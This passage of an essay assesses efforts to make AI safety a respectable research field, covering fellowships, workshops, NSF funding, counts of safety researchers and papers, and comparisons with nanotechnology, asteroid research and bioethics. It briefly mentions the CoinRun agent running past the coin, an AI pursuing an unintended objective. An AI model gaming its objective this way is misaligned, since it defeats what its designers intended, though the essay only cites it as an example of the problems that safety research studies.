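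Bengio is the best-known possible recruit. One commenter on *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* had found him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier and thought that a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another said that Krueger, then a student in Montreal, ran safety meetings there and had done a lot to interest Bengio. These are brief recollections by people who supported the cause. If they are right, a student and a conference did more than any paper to win over one of the field's most respected researchers. That would support building a community more than it would support choosing research topics that referees like.

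### Forty doctoral fellows

Open Philanthropy also paid doctoral students directly. It looked for excellent machine learning researchers interested in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their work, and it let them decide which research would be most valuable.

| Class | Fellows | Estimated cost over five years | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | More than 180 |
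| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | More than 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | More than 380 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | 397 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | Not given |

The five classes of fellows cost Open Philanthropy about $8.7 million, or roughly $218,000 per fellow. In 2020 it had more than twice as many applicants as in either earlier year. It accepted only one applicant in a hundred in 2021 and chose its largest class in 2022. The fellowships, the grants to Berkeley and the first Montreal grant total about $29 million, slightly less than the single $30 million grant Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017.

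Fellows in AI safety programmes did not always research safety. Of Open Philanthropy's seven 2018 fellows, three had profiles that clearly described safety research: Aditi Raghunathan studied reliability against adversaries, Felix Berkenkamp studied robots that explore safely, and Ruth Fong tried to explain what neural networks represent. Another fellow, Noam Brown, had built Libratus, the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker.

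The following year's profiles, in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019), were more related to safety. About six of the eight mentioned robustness, interpretability, human values or safe behaviour. But Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale a single neural network towards trillions of parameters, which is capabilities research by almost any definition. He was also interested in the technology's risks.

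Five years after their awards, some of these fellows were doing very different kinds of work. Raghunathan was a professor at Carnegie Mellon and still worked on robustness. Brown was at OpenAI, working on models that reason at length before they answer. Gomez ran Cohere, which he had co-founded to sell language models to businesses. In the break-even model, Brown's and Gomez's work would probably add to *c*, the harm from recruits who make AI more capable. But both had done impressive research before receiving the fellowship, so the fellowship may have had little effect on what they did next.

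Three careers are too few to show what happened to all forty fellows, and nobody appears to have published a study of the whole group. Even a complete list of their careers would not show how many went into safety research because of the fellowship. Applicants already had to be interested in the long-term effects of AI, and *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) also invited students who had other funding but liked the programme's mission and community. Such students might have written the same theses without the fellowship.

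### Workshops at the main conferences

A workshop is usually a day of talks and posters attached to a larger conference. Its organisers choose the subject and the speakers, and its referees are generally more forgiving than the main conference's. A student can show unfinished work on safety there to people who came for something else. A workshop paper helps the student's career less than a main conference paper would, because hiring committees give workshop papers little weight.

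ICML had a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" in 2016, ICLR had one on safe machine learning in 2019, and NeurIPS had an "ML Safety Workshop" in 2022. The titles changed from "reliable" to "safety", which fits Hendrycks and Woodside's impression that the word "safety" was becoming more acceptable. Krueger credited the earliest such workshop with giving the subject some legitimacy.

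Attendance figures would not be much evidence of recruitment, because someone already at ICML may listen to three safety talks on a free afternoon and go back to computer vision. To measure recruitment, organisers would have to ask attendees what they worked on before the workshop, then ask what they are working on a few years later.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

In 2014 Russell thought it "conceivable but unlikely" that the National Science Foundation (NSF) would pay for research on AI safety. The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, with up to $1.5 million per project, and one of its aims was to "create a community of researchers". The NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, so the programme isn't clear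 evidence that the government decided on its own that the subject was respectable.

The call for proposals included several ideas from safety research. One failure it aimed to prevent was "competently achieving unintended objectives," which is what the CoinRun program did when it ran past the coin. It encouraged methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, much as Hendrycks and Woodside had recommended. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, despite that topic's popularity at conferences.

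The first round funded 11 projects for a total of $10.9 million, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. Two dealt with generative AI, one of them a Harvard project with "Near and Long Term" in its title. Most of the others concerned robots, self-driving cars, power grids or reinforcement learning with guarantees. For example, a University of Virginia team planned to invent rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, and then correct the software.

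Engineers who work on preventing car crashes already care about safety without a campaign to persuade them, and many of these teams would probably have sought money for similar research from another programme. The $10 million planned for the 2023 fiscal year was also a small share of the agency's AI spending, a little over 1 percent of the more than $800 million that GovCIO reported for that year.

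### How many people worked on safety

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, collected several counts of safety researchers in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). One came from 80,000 Hours, which runs the podcast Christiano appeared on. Others used AI Watch, a database kept by Issa Rice, and a yearly literature review by a forum writer called Larks.

| Count | Result | Who is included |
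|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | Fewer than 100 | People working on how to make AI safe, by the organisation's own estimate |
| Alignment Forum, from late 2018 | 94 | Everyone who had posted; Leech knew of 37 who worked full-time |
| Larks's review, 2019 | About 110 | AI researchers who had published that year |
| 80,000 Hours email group | 400 | Members, nearly all of them junior |
| AI Watch | 778 | Everyone listed, including inactive people and some concerned with other existential risks |

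The highest figure is about 21 times the number of full-time researchers on the Alignment Forum. Most of this gap comes from differences in who is counted, so comparing an early figure from one row with a later figure from another wouldn't measure growth. The counts also miss most academics who study robustness or interpretability for reasons other than AI safety.

Leech tried to estimate how much those academics contributed. He started with all the academic computer scientists working on AI, of whom he thought there were between 84,000 and 103,000, and multiplied by the share of their work that was relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

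relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

*C* is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and *CS* is the part of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety. *S* is the share that goes directly into short-term safety, and *SL* is the part of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety. Leech then assumed that a unit of this work was 80 percent less effective than a unit of research aimed explicitly at AGI.

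To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose there are 90,000 academics, *C* is 90 percent, *CS* and *S* are 5 percent each, and *SL* is 10 percent. The relevant share is then 0.95 percent, or the work of 855 people. After the 80 percent discount, that equals 171 people working directly on AGI safety, more than Larks counted. If *SL* is 1 percent instead, the result falls to 17. The result depends heavily on whether work on present systems helps with much more capable ones, which is where Hendrycks and Yudkowsky disagree. Leech had high confidence that academics made a notable contribution but low confidence in his particular estimates.

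One commenter thought that alignment probably required focused attention, and guessed that researchers in or close to the effective altruism movement had done about 70 percent of the valuable work. With the invented numbers above and 110 such researchers, academics would have done the other 30 percent if the discount were about 95 percent. The commenter also doubted that senior professors would help much, because most students doing safety research at universities had supervisors without very good ideas about long-term alignment.

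Even if Leech's estimate is right, the credibility strategy deserves little credit for the academic achievements he listed. Most of them, such as early work on inferring a person's goals from behaviour, began before 2015. His other example was the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which worked on many relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. Academics evidently had their own reasons to do such research.

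Safety was still a very small part of AI research at the end of this period. Hendrycks had judged that about 2 percent of NeurIPS 2021 papers were related to safety. The University of Oxford (2024), announcing an appeal by 25 experts, estimated the share at 1 to 3 percent of all AI publications. The figures cover different sets of papers, so they can't show a trend, but both are far below the 30 percent that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted.

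### Who would have come anyway

No published study appears to separate the people this strategy recruited from those who would have done the work anyway. Most of the people whose histories are known already had reasons to do it. Russell, Christiano and Hendrycks were already worried about advanced AI, while Dietterich and many of the engineers funded by the National Science Foundation had their own reasons to study reliability. The strategy may have recruited Bengio and some of the students in Montreal and Berkeley, but nobody has published what those students would otherwise have done.

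Asking participants how a programme affected them has limits. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?* cautions that mainly engaged and successful alumni responded, and that their opinions about what the programme did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect. A successful researcher may sincerely credit a programme for a career that would have gone much the same way without it.

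If Open Philanthropy's staff had kept a ranking of applicants for the doctoral fellowship, they could have learned more by comparing the fellows with the applicants who just missed a place. Suppose that after five years 60 percent of the 40 fellows worked on safety, compared with 40 percent of 40 applicants who just missed. The 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so it might still be due to chance. The comparison would also measure only the fellowship's effect on people who had already applied. To find out whether respected safety papers bring people into the field, somebody would have to follow students who had never thought of applying.

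## How other fields turned fringe concerns into respectable research

Machine learning conferences have published work on AI safety for only about ten years, which is too short to show how seeking respectability affects a field in the long run. Some older fields that also began on the fringe have histories covering several decades, and sociologists have used such histories to explain why some unpopular ideas become respectable and others don't.

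### Movements and boundaries in science

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treated groups of researchers who pursue a shared programme despite resistance from colleagues much as other sociologists treat political movements. They proposed four conditions that help such a movement. It is more likely to appear when eminent people are unhappy with the direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed when it can get jobs, money and prestige, and when its members have places to meet possible recruits regularly, such as laboratories and conferences. Members also have to present their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people already in the field.

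By 2017 AI safety had an eminent critic in Russell, funding from Musk and Open Philanthropy, Krueger's safety meetings in Montreal, and the machine learning problems set out in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

MIRI knew about this theory before most of that happened. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, interviewed Frickel for the institute's website (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser, 2014). Frickel said the belief that the best new ideas drive science was largely mistaken. He thought good ideas were necessary, but that they win when their supporters build alliances and organise. His example was climate change, where scientists had the data but their opponents organised first and blocked policies to cut emissions. The example also shows that organising well can help people who are wrong.

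*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for a few generalisations about helpful conditions, since they don't explain how particular institutions and networks changed anyone's mind. The theory is also hard to apply to the credibility strategy, because Frickel and Gross set out to explain how a movement gains prestige and a stable place in universities. A movement could gain both while its members gradually dropped their original idea, which is what critics of reframing fear.

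Scholars have also studied the resistance to fringe concerns. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) used "boundary-work" to mean the way scientists describe science to set it apart from whatever they want to keep outside. They change the description depending on the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall told audiences that science was practical and based on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but emphasised theory and knowledge for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Science has all these qualities, so Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith. Scientists use boundary-work to take over a subject, to keep rivals out, or to avoid blame for what other people do with their results.

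Gieryn's example of keeping rivals out is George Combe, who promoted phrenology, the claim that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character, in early 19th-century Edinburgh. The city's anatomists complained that Combe had a quasi-religious mission, that his theories were too vague to test and that he appealed to the public over the heads of experts. The philosopher William Hamilton reported experiments that contradicted Combe's claims about one part of the brain. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He failed to get a chair at the university, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenology section. Psychologists later adopted some ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, without admitting Combe to their profession.

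Sceptics made similar complaints about AI risk before 2015, but the resemblance is little help in judging who was right. Combe was wrong about skulls even though the anatomists who opposed him had careers to protect.

### Asteroids and artificial volcanoes

For much of the 20th century, few scientists worried about an asteroid hitting the Earth. Geologists preferred to explain the past through slow processes, and sudden catastrophes reminded many of them of Noah's flood. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two nuclear chemists published a paper in *Science* about a thin layer of clay from when the dinosaurs died out. The clay contained far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the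 sunlight.

Luis Alvarez's Nobel Prize helped the paper get attention. But other laboratories could also measure iridium in clay of the same age, and they found it around the world. In 1991 geologists identified a huge buried crater in Mexico as the likely site of the impact. Alvarez won people over despite comparing the palaeontologists who opposed him to stamp collectors.

Although the paper was about the distant past, it made the present danger of asteroid and comet impacts easier to discuss. In 1992 a NASA committee proposed a telescope survey called Spaceguard, a name taken from an Arthur C. Clarke novel. Two years later astronomers watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and it met that target a little late. In 2022 it deliberately flew a spacecraft into a small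 asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

Research on asteroid impacts kept nearly all of the original concern as it became respectable. Astronomers could count the large asteroids they had found and estimate how many remained, so publishable progress was also progress against the danger. AI safety has no comparable measure of progress.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by adding sulphur to the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested it in the 1970s. Many climate scientists avoided the subject because they feared studying it would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, argued in the journal *Climatic Change* that scientists should study it. He wrote that cutting emissions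 was a much better solution but that attempts to do so had failed. Some colleagues had not wanted the article to appear, and the journal printed commentaries alongside it.

Crutzen reported no new experiment. He contributed mainly his reputation, which made the subject safer for other scientists to write about. Many papers based on computer models followed, and in 2009 the Royal Society published a report on geoengineering. The original concern survived because Crutzen had stated it openly. His support did not end the objection, however, and researchers have managed very few outdoor tests. A Harvard team abandoned its planned experiment in 2024 after years of opposition.

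### Consciousness and neural networks

In the 1980s many neuroscientists thought consciousness was a subject for philosophers, or for colleagues close to retirement. In 1990 Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, and Christof Koch, a much younger neuroscientist, argued that it was time to study consciousness in the brain. They put off defining it and concentrated on visual awareness.

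This choice suited laboratory work. If an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, the viewer usually sees one picture and then the other, although nothing on the screen changes. Researchers can look for brain activity that switches along with the experience. A student could base a thesis on such an experiment without first defining consciousness.

The narrower question left out what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "hard problem", because identifying the brain activity that accompanies an experience doesn't explain why anybody has experiences at all. In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural basis for consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded. Koch favours an account of consciousness called integrated information theory, which more than a hundred researchers described as pseudoscience in a letter the same year. People who studied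 consciousness, which had been outside respectable neuroscience a generation earlier, were now doing boundary-work themselves by trying to exclude a theory from science.

Neural network researchers had a working method long before their field was widely respected. A 1986 paper in *Nature*, co-written by Hinton, popularised backpropagation, the procedure still used to train neural networks. By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers had moved on to techniques with clearer mathematical guarantees, which often worked better on the small datasets of the time. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began providing money and regular meetings, two of the conditions on Frickel and Gross's list, to a small group led by Hinton that included Bengio and LeCun.

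In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues published a way to train neural networks with many layers by preparing one layer at a time. The paper revived interest in such networks, but only results such as the 2012 victory in the ImageNet contest convinced most of the field. Researchers then largely stopped using the 2006 technique, because larger datasets, faster chips and simpler adjustments had made it unnecessary. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's argument that early work may matter more for the people it brings in than for its methods.

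The belief that large networks of simple units could learn almost anything survived intact. Interest in the brain, which had drawn Hinton to the subject, had less influence as the field grew, because engineers adopted whatever improved results. No famous outsider had to vouch for neural networks, and the people who persisted with them became famous because the networks worked.

### How nanotechnology left Drexler behind

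In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described tiny machines called assemblers, which would bond atoms a few at a time to build almost anything that the laws of nature allow. He expected them to transform medicine and manufacturing, and warned for years about their dangers. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, credits Drexler's writing with making the word "nanotechnology" widely known, although a Japanese engineer had coined it in 1974 for very precise machining. Jones, a physicist who worked in the field and took sides in its debates, observed that Drexler had a doctorate from MIT but had never become part of any of the relevant scientific communities. Drexler also had links with transhumanism, as did the early advocates of AI safety.

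Drexler won over the public and some politicians before he won over many chemists. Garfinkel (1990) questioned the technical basis of Drexler's ideas in *Whole Earth Review*, and according to the magazine's introduction, the public debate had included no such criticism until then. Drexler later testified to a Senate subcommittee. Al Gore, then a few months from becoming vice-president, said he couldn't remember a more interesting panel, according to the newspaper *Creative Loafing*.

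By the late 1990s nanotechnology also seemed to be gaining scientific respect. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) described a conference held by Drexler's Foresight Institute the previous November, with Steven Chu, a recent Nobel laureate in physics, as the main speaker. The magazine also asked whether the fast-growing science would leave Drexler behind. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* reports that in May 1999 another laureate, the chemist Richard Smalley, told Congress that nanotechnology would affect health and wealth at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and synthetic polymers combined.

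The American government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. McCray (2005), a historian, writes in *Will Small be Beautiful?* that spending soon rose to almost $1 billion a year, and that the initiative's advocates had marketed it with optimistic pictures of a transformed society. Very little of this money supported research on assemblers. Chemists, physicists and materials scientists could now get funding by describing existing research as nanotechnology. Jones thought this suited everyone involved, because fields that had products, such as the fine powders in sunscreen, made the grander promises look credible and gained some glamour in return.

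An early version of a 2003 bill in Congress to increase nanotechnology spending called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's proposal, was feasible. The final version asked instead about "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures. Scientists had already achieved this, so there was little left to find out. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, wrote that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted approaching a senator's staff to get the original study removed. Nanotechnology Now (2003) quoted the science writer Philip Ball, who thought the law's wording seemed designed to avoid mentioning Drexler's model.

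Mark Modzelewski, the alliance's president, explained the change in terms that fit Gieryn's account. In remarks reprinted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said "the legitimate scientific community" had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions." Smalley had also turned against Drexler, and in a published debate that December he accused Drexler of frightening children with an imaginary monster. Kaplan and Radin's *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011) treats the debate as part of a political process that settled whose work counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it.

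In early 2005, the National Research Council started the review that the law required, according to Keiper (2005). Its report discussed Drexler's proposals after all, concluding that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve and recommending that experiments be funded. By then *The incredible shrinking man*, a *Wired* profile (Regis, 2004), had described Drexler as an outcast from the industry he inspired.

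Drexler complained that interest in more fashionable subjects had "diverted resources into short-term efforts that are well worth doing". Soares and Wentworth make much the same complaint about AI safety, where the word "alignment" changed meaning in a similar way to "nanotechnology" in chemistry.

Jones pointed out that most of the fields involved were well established before anyone called them nanotechnology, and that they had their own leaders and aims, so mainstream scientists didn't simply steal Drexler's subject. More importantly, Drexler may have been wrong about assemblers. If they can't work, the officials who declined to fund them saved public money. The case shows that a respected field can keep a founder's vocabulary and drop his programme, but not that the world lost anything as a result.

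AI safety also has an advantage Drexler lacked. Hinton and Bengio have said publicly that they fear human extinction, whereas Smalley promoted nanotechnology in general and then attacked the part Drexler cared about most.

### Muehlhauser's case studies for Open Philanthropy

After leaving MIRI, Muehlhauser (2017) studied this history for Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. He suggested several reasons why molecular nanotechnology had grown so slowly, and found the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Advocates in both fields had sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of the scientists in neighbouring fields, whom they most needed to recruit. Those scientists then worked to keep them out. According to a cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser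 warned might be biased, professional societies of cryobiologists changed their rules to exclude cryonicists, and some members threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

This is the best historical argument for starting with publishable research, and it is close to Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to contribute more than one complains. But Muehlhauser was very uncertain about it, because he thought doubts about whether the technologies would ever work might fully explain the slow growth.

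His other cases were mostly successes. He concluded that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. The field he studied most closely was bioethics. In the 1960s heart transplants and medical scandals raised moral questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took up these questions instead, supported by perhaps $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other early funders through the 1970s. When courts and government commissions needed experts, bioethicists could fill the role. In 1972 no American medical school that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 the share requiring one had reached 84 percent.

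Bioethicists gained authority by preparing for questions that somebody else would eventually need to answer, not by winning the respect of doctors, many of whom were annoyed by their success. This supports Hendrycks and Woodside's argument for being ready for a crisis. It gives less support to their argument for pleasing reviewers, since bioethics owed much of its success to institutes that hired their own scholars and started their own journal. A safety institute could do the same without publishing at NeurIPS.

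Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, spread through the legal profession. Muehlhauser relied here on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran economics courses for law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. He also created fellowships for economics students who wanted a law degree, and 16 of the 33 fellows became academics. A foundation then paid for centres at a few leading law schools, and other schools followed to keep up.

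Other parts of the American conservative legal movement went wrong at first, including its early law firms, which depended on local businessmen who tended to abandon their free-market principles when regulation favoured their companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz explained this problem to the movement's donors in a report, and many of them moved their money elsewhere. Like Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, the donors could change course because they still had a goal to judge the work against.

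Wealthy allies can also be the main reason an idea spreads. Muehlhauser thought this was probably true of neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics that began among a small group of intellectuals in 1938 and came to dominate policy by the 1980s. Its recommendations benefited large companies, which helped promote them. He doubted that the movement's methods would work as well for ideas without such supporters. In AI safety, learning from human feedback had commercial backing, but research that would delay a product does not.

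### Whether endorsement or a method came first

The five main cases did not follow a single order.

| Field | What first gave it standing | What happened to the original aim |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts | A measurement, made by a team that included a Nobel laureate | Survived and led to sky surveys |
| Solar geoengineering | A Nobel laureate's support | Survived, with few outdoor tests |
| Consciousness | A Nobel laureate's support, with a narrower question to study | Survived in part |
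| Neural networks | A method that eventually gave striking results | Survived, with less interest in the brain |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Public attention, then eminent support for a broader subject | Largely shut out |

Publishable work served the original aim best in asteroid research and neural networks, where a good result was clearly a step towards that aim. Endorsement alone opened up discussion of geoengineering but didn't give researchers a way to settle the dispute over testing it. In AI, the publishable problems came first, in 2016, and the most famous endorsements followed in 2023. AI safety still lacks a score that reliably measures progress against the main danger, so it probably has more in common with consciousness research than with asteroid surveys. AI safety and consciousness research both made progress on questions that were easier to study than the one that first attracted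 people.

Only some of these cases involve fear. Nobody worked on neural networks before 2012 to prevent a disaster, and a researcher who wants to understand consciousness has no reason to hide that aim once the subject is acceptable. Asteroid impacts and solar geoengineering are closer to AI safety, but scientists in both fields were soon discussing the danger openly, so neither is much of a test of reframing.

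### The failures that nobody wrote about

People remember four of the five cases because they succeeded. Three involved a Nobel laureate at the start, but such support is less powerful than this suggests, because other laureates have failed. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C against cancer without persuading most doctors. Brian Josephson, a laureate in physics, has defended research on telepathy, which remains on the fringe.

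Frickel and Gross tried to reduce this bias by including failed movements. Frickel still told Muehlhauser that case studies alone cannot produce general conclusions, and that he wanted systematic comparisons between disciplines and over long periods. Muehlhauser chose his own cases partly because they resembled AI risk research and partly because good sources existed. Cryonics and nanotechnology left plenty of records because their advocates wrote a lot. Five researchers who gave up on an idea after a few rejected papers would probably have left no records.

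Successful fields also revise their own histories. Jones noted that popular accounts of nanotechnology often begin with physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture, although it had little effect at the time and people called it the founding event only later. Some of these accounts leave out Drexler. If AI safety becomes an established science, its textbooks may well begin with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whether or not that paper changed many minds in 2016.

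## Whether credibility still needs to be won after 2023

In 2015, a student who wanted to write a thesis on controlling advanced AI had few possible supervisors besides Russell. Ten years later, Saphra told Transformer that AI safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no shortage of students for it. Safety papers once helped persuade departments that the subject was legitimate. Where departments already accept this, another paper has to be useful in some other way or reach people the earlier ones missed.

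### Safety papers at the main conferences

The most recent count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post with a public database. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 from their titles and abstracts, separating safety research on advanced systems from work on fairness, truthfulness and ordinary reliability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a wider category, "responsible AI", which also includes privacy, fairness and explainability. It searched for keywords in papers from the same three conferences, AAAI's conference and two ethics conferences.

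| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Responsible AI papers at six conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 329 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 489 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 644 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 696 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 992 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,521 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | Not yet counted |

The LessWrong count includes only 215 safety papers published at the three conferences by the end of 2023 and 2,113 published since, which is more than 90 percent of the total. The number grew fastest between 2023 and 2024. Authors usually start work many months before a conference, so work on many of the 2024 papers probably began in the year after ChatGPT came out, which was also the year of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. The 215 earlier papers are unlikely to have done more than ChatGPT to attract the people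 who wrote the later ones.

The classifier read only titles and abstracts, so it recorded how authors described their work. It would have put a 2019 paper that discussed only reliability in the reliability category, even if its author feared extinction. An ordinary 2026 paper on training chatbots may go into the safety category because it includes a sentence about misalignment. Some of the increase therefore reflects a change in what authors are willing to write, and some is probably safetywashing. The classifier didn't apply the safety label unusually broadly, though. It labelled 0.7 percent of the 2021 papers as safety research, well below Hendrycks's estimate for that year's NeurIPS.

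Stanford's wider category made up about 8 percent of the papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. Stanford found 641 papers on "security and safety" at six conferences that year, fewer than the LessWrong count for three, probably in part because Stanford puts much interpretability research under transparency. This mismatch makes it unclear whether research on advanced systems has added to the older work on responsible AI or partly replaced it.

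The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, looks beyond conferences. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Annual output rose by 312 percent, but safety was still about 2 percent of AI research. ETO defines safety broadly, and its software sometimes counts articles that aren't about safety.

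Much of the growth is in places that the early grants to Berkeley and Montreal didn't reach. According to ETO's *AI safety*, output grew by 66 percent in the United States and 365 percent in China between 2019 and 2024, although American institutions still had more articles in total. Stanford's count for 2025 has 812 responsible AI papers from China and 394 from the United States, compared with 322 and 788 a year earlier. A change that large in one year may partly come from how the papers were counted, but ETO's figures also show faster growth in China.

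Conferences have also given the subject a formal place. AAAI, whose 2008 panel was sceptical, held special tracks on AI alignment at its 2025 and 2026 conferences. Language Log's *Alignment* reprints the 2026 invitation, which calls it "crucial" that the goals and actions of increasingly capable systems match human values. The first topic it lists is how to model people's preferences, which could help to control a superintelligence but could just as easily help to improve a chatbot.

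*You should go to ML conferences*, another forum post, estimates that about a third of the best-paper awards at one year's ICML went to work relevant to safety or alignment. This is one reader's judgement of a short list, but the people who choose ICML's best papers had no reason to please the safety community, and such a list would have been surprising in 2016. The post adds that hundreds of conference papers give safety concerns as part of their motivation.

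### Where the recruits come from now

Safety organisations and their donors account for a shrinking share of these papers. A full-text search for the LessWrong count found ties to a list of such organisations and funders in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 retrievable papers from 2026. Across all years, the figure was about 600 of 2,300, which implies roughly a third of the papers before 2026. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequent charitable funder, appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the trend.

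Most of the people now publishing on safety entered the field without a grant or a job from the organisations that wanted to recruit them. The credibility strategy may still have influenced them. A student in Shanghai, for example, may have chosen the subject after reading a well-known safety paper, and a search of acknowledgements would not find that. The compilers suggest studying citations next, which could at least show whether the newcomers build on the earlier work.

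Training programmes have more applicants than they can take. Transformer reported in 2025 that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, though from a very low starting point. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports 31 fellows, and the programme accepted about a third of its applicants that summer, so probably fewer than a hundred people applied. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, in summer 2024, and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. Applications therefore grew about twelvefold in the first two years and less than doubled in the next two.

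According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 received offers. Another 63 whom mentors had ranked went on a waiting list. If an impressive paper persuades ten more people to apply, the main effect will be ten more rejections. The field gains if the newcomers are better than those MATS would otherwise have chosen, or if the rejected ones find another way in, such as a doctorate. But greater respect for the subject can't quickly fix a shortage of mentors.

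AI companies also pay outsiders to do safety research. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* describes four-month fellowships that pay $3,850 a week in the United States and provide about $15,000 a month for computing. The total is more than $120,000 per fellow, over half of what Open Philanthropy spent on a doctoral fellow in five years. More than 80 percent of earlier fellows produced papers or other public technical work. The programme also covers capabilities-related subjects such as reinforcement learning. Anthropic says openly that one purpose of the safety fellowships is to reduce catastrophic risks from future models. Hendrycks and his colleagues had played down that motive for an academic audience in 2021.

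OpenAI has a similar programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that each fellow must produce a substantial output, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Applicants need letters of reference but not academic credentials. Publishing is now a condition of some safety jobs, so many of these papers would be written even if nobody were trying to make the subject respectable.

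### The case for stopping

Critics of further investment in credibility can argue that publishing now attracts few additional people. Suppose a year of publishable work brings in only 0.1 recruits who would not otherwise have joined, and each spends three years on work that is 20 percent relevant. Under the break-even model, publishing is then worthwhile only if the publishable work is at least 94 percent as relevant as the best alternative. Nobody has measured the 0.1, but it is hard to argue that a paper attracts as many additional people in 2026 as it did when the three conferences together accepted nine safety papers a year.

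Publishing also remains slow. NeurIPS set a deadline of May 6, 2026 for full papers and promised decisions on September 24, 141 days later, which is about as long as OpenAI's entire 144-day fellowship. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* allowed 99 days between the deadline and the final decision. Models change faster than this. Stanford's 2026 AI Index used GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's entry when it compared what companies report about their models, and by that summer METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Preprints avoid the delay, but review then adds only the conference's approval, which matters less if the conference already accepts the subject.

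The reviewing system is under strain as well. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions to the main technical track of its 2026 conference. NeurIPS introduced a track for position papers in 2025, and so many reviewers failed to deliver their reviews that the organisers had to find emergency replacements and announce decisions late. NeurIPS (2026) apologised to authors who had missed the chance to resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Reviewers who are late in 2026 may have the reviews of their own papers withheld. Arguments about existential risk often take the form of position papers, as Ngo's did, so some of the most candid safety papers depended on a particularly unreliable part of the reviewing system.

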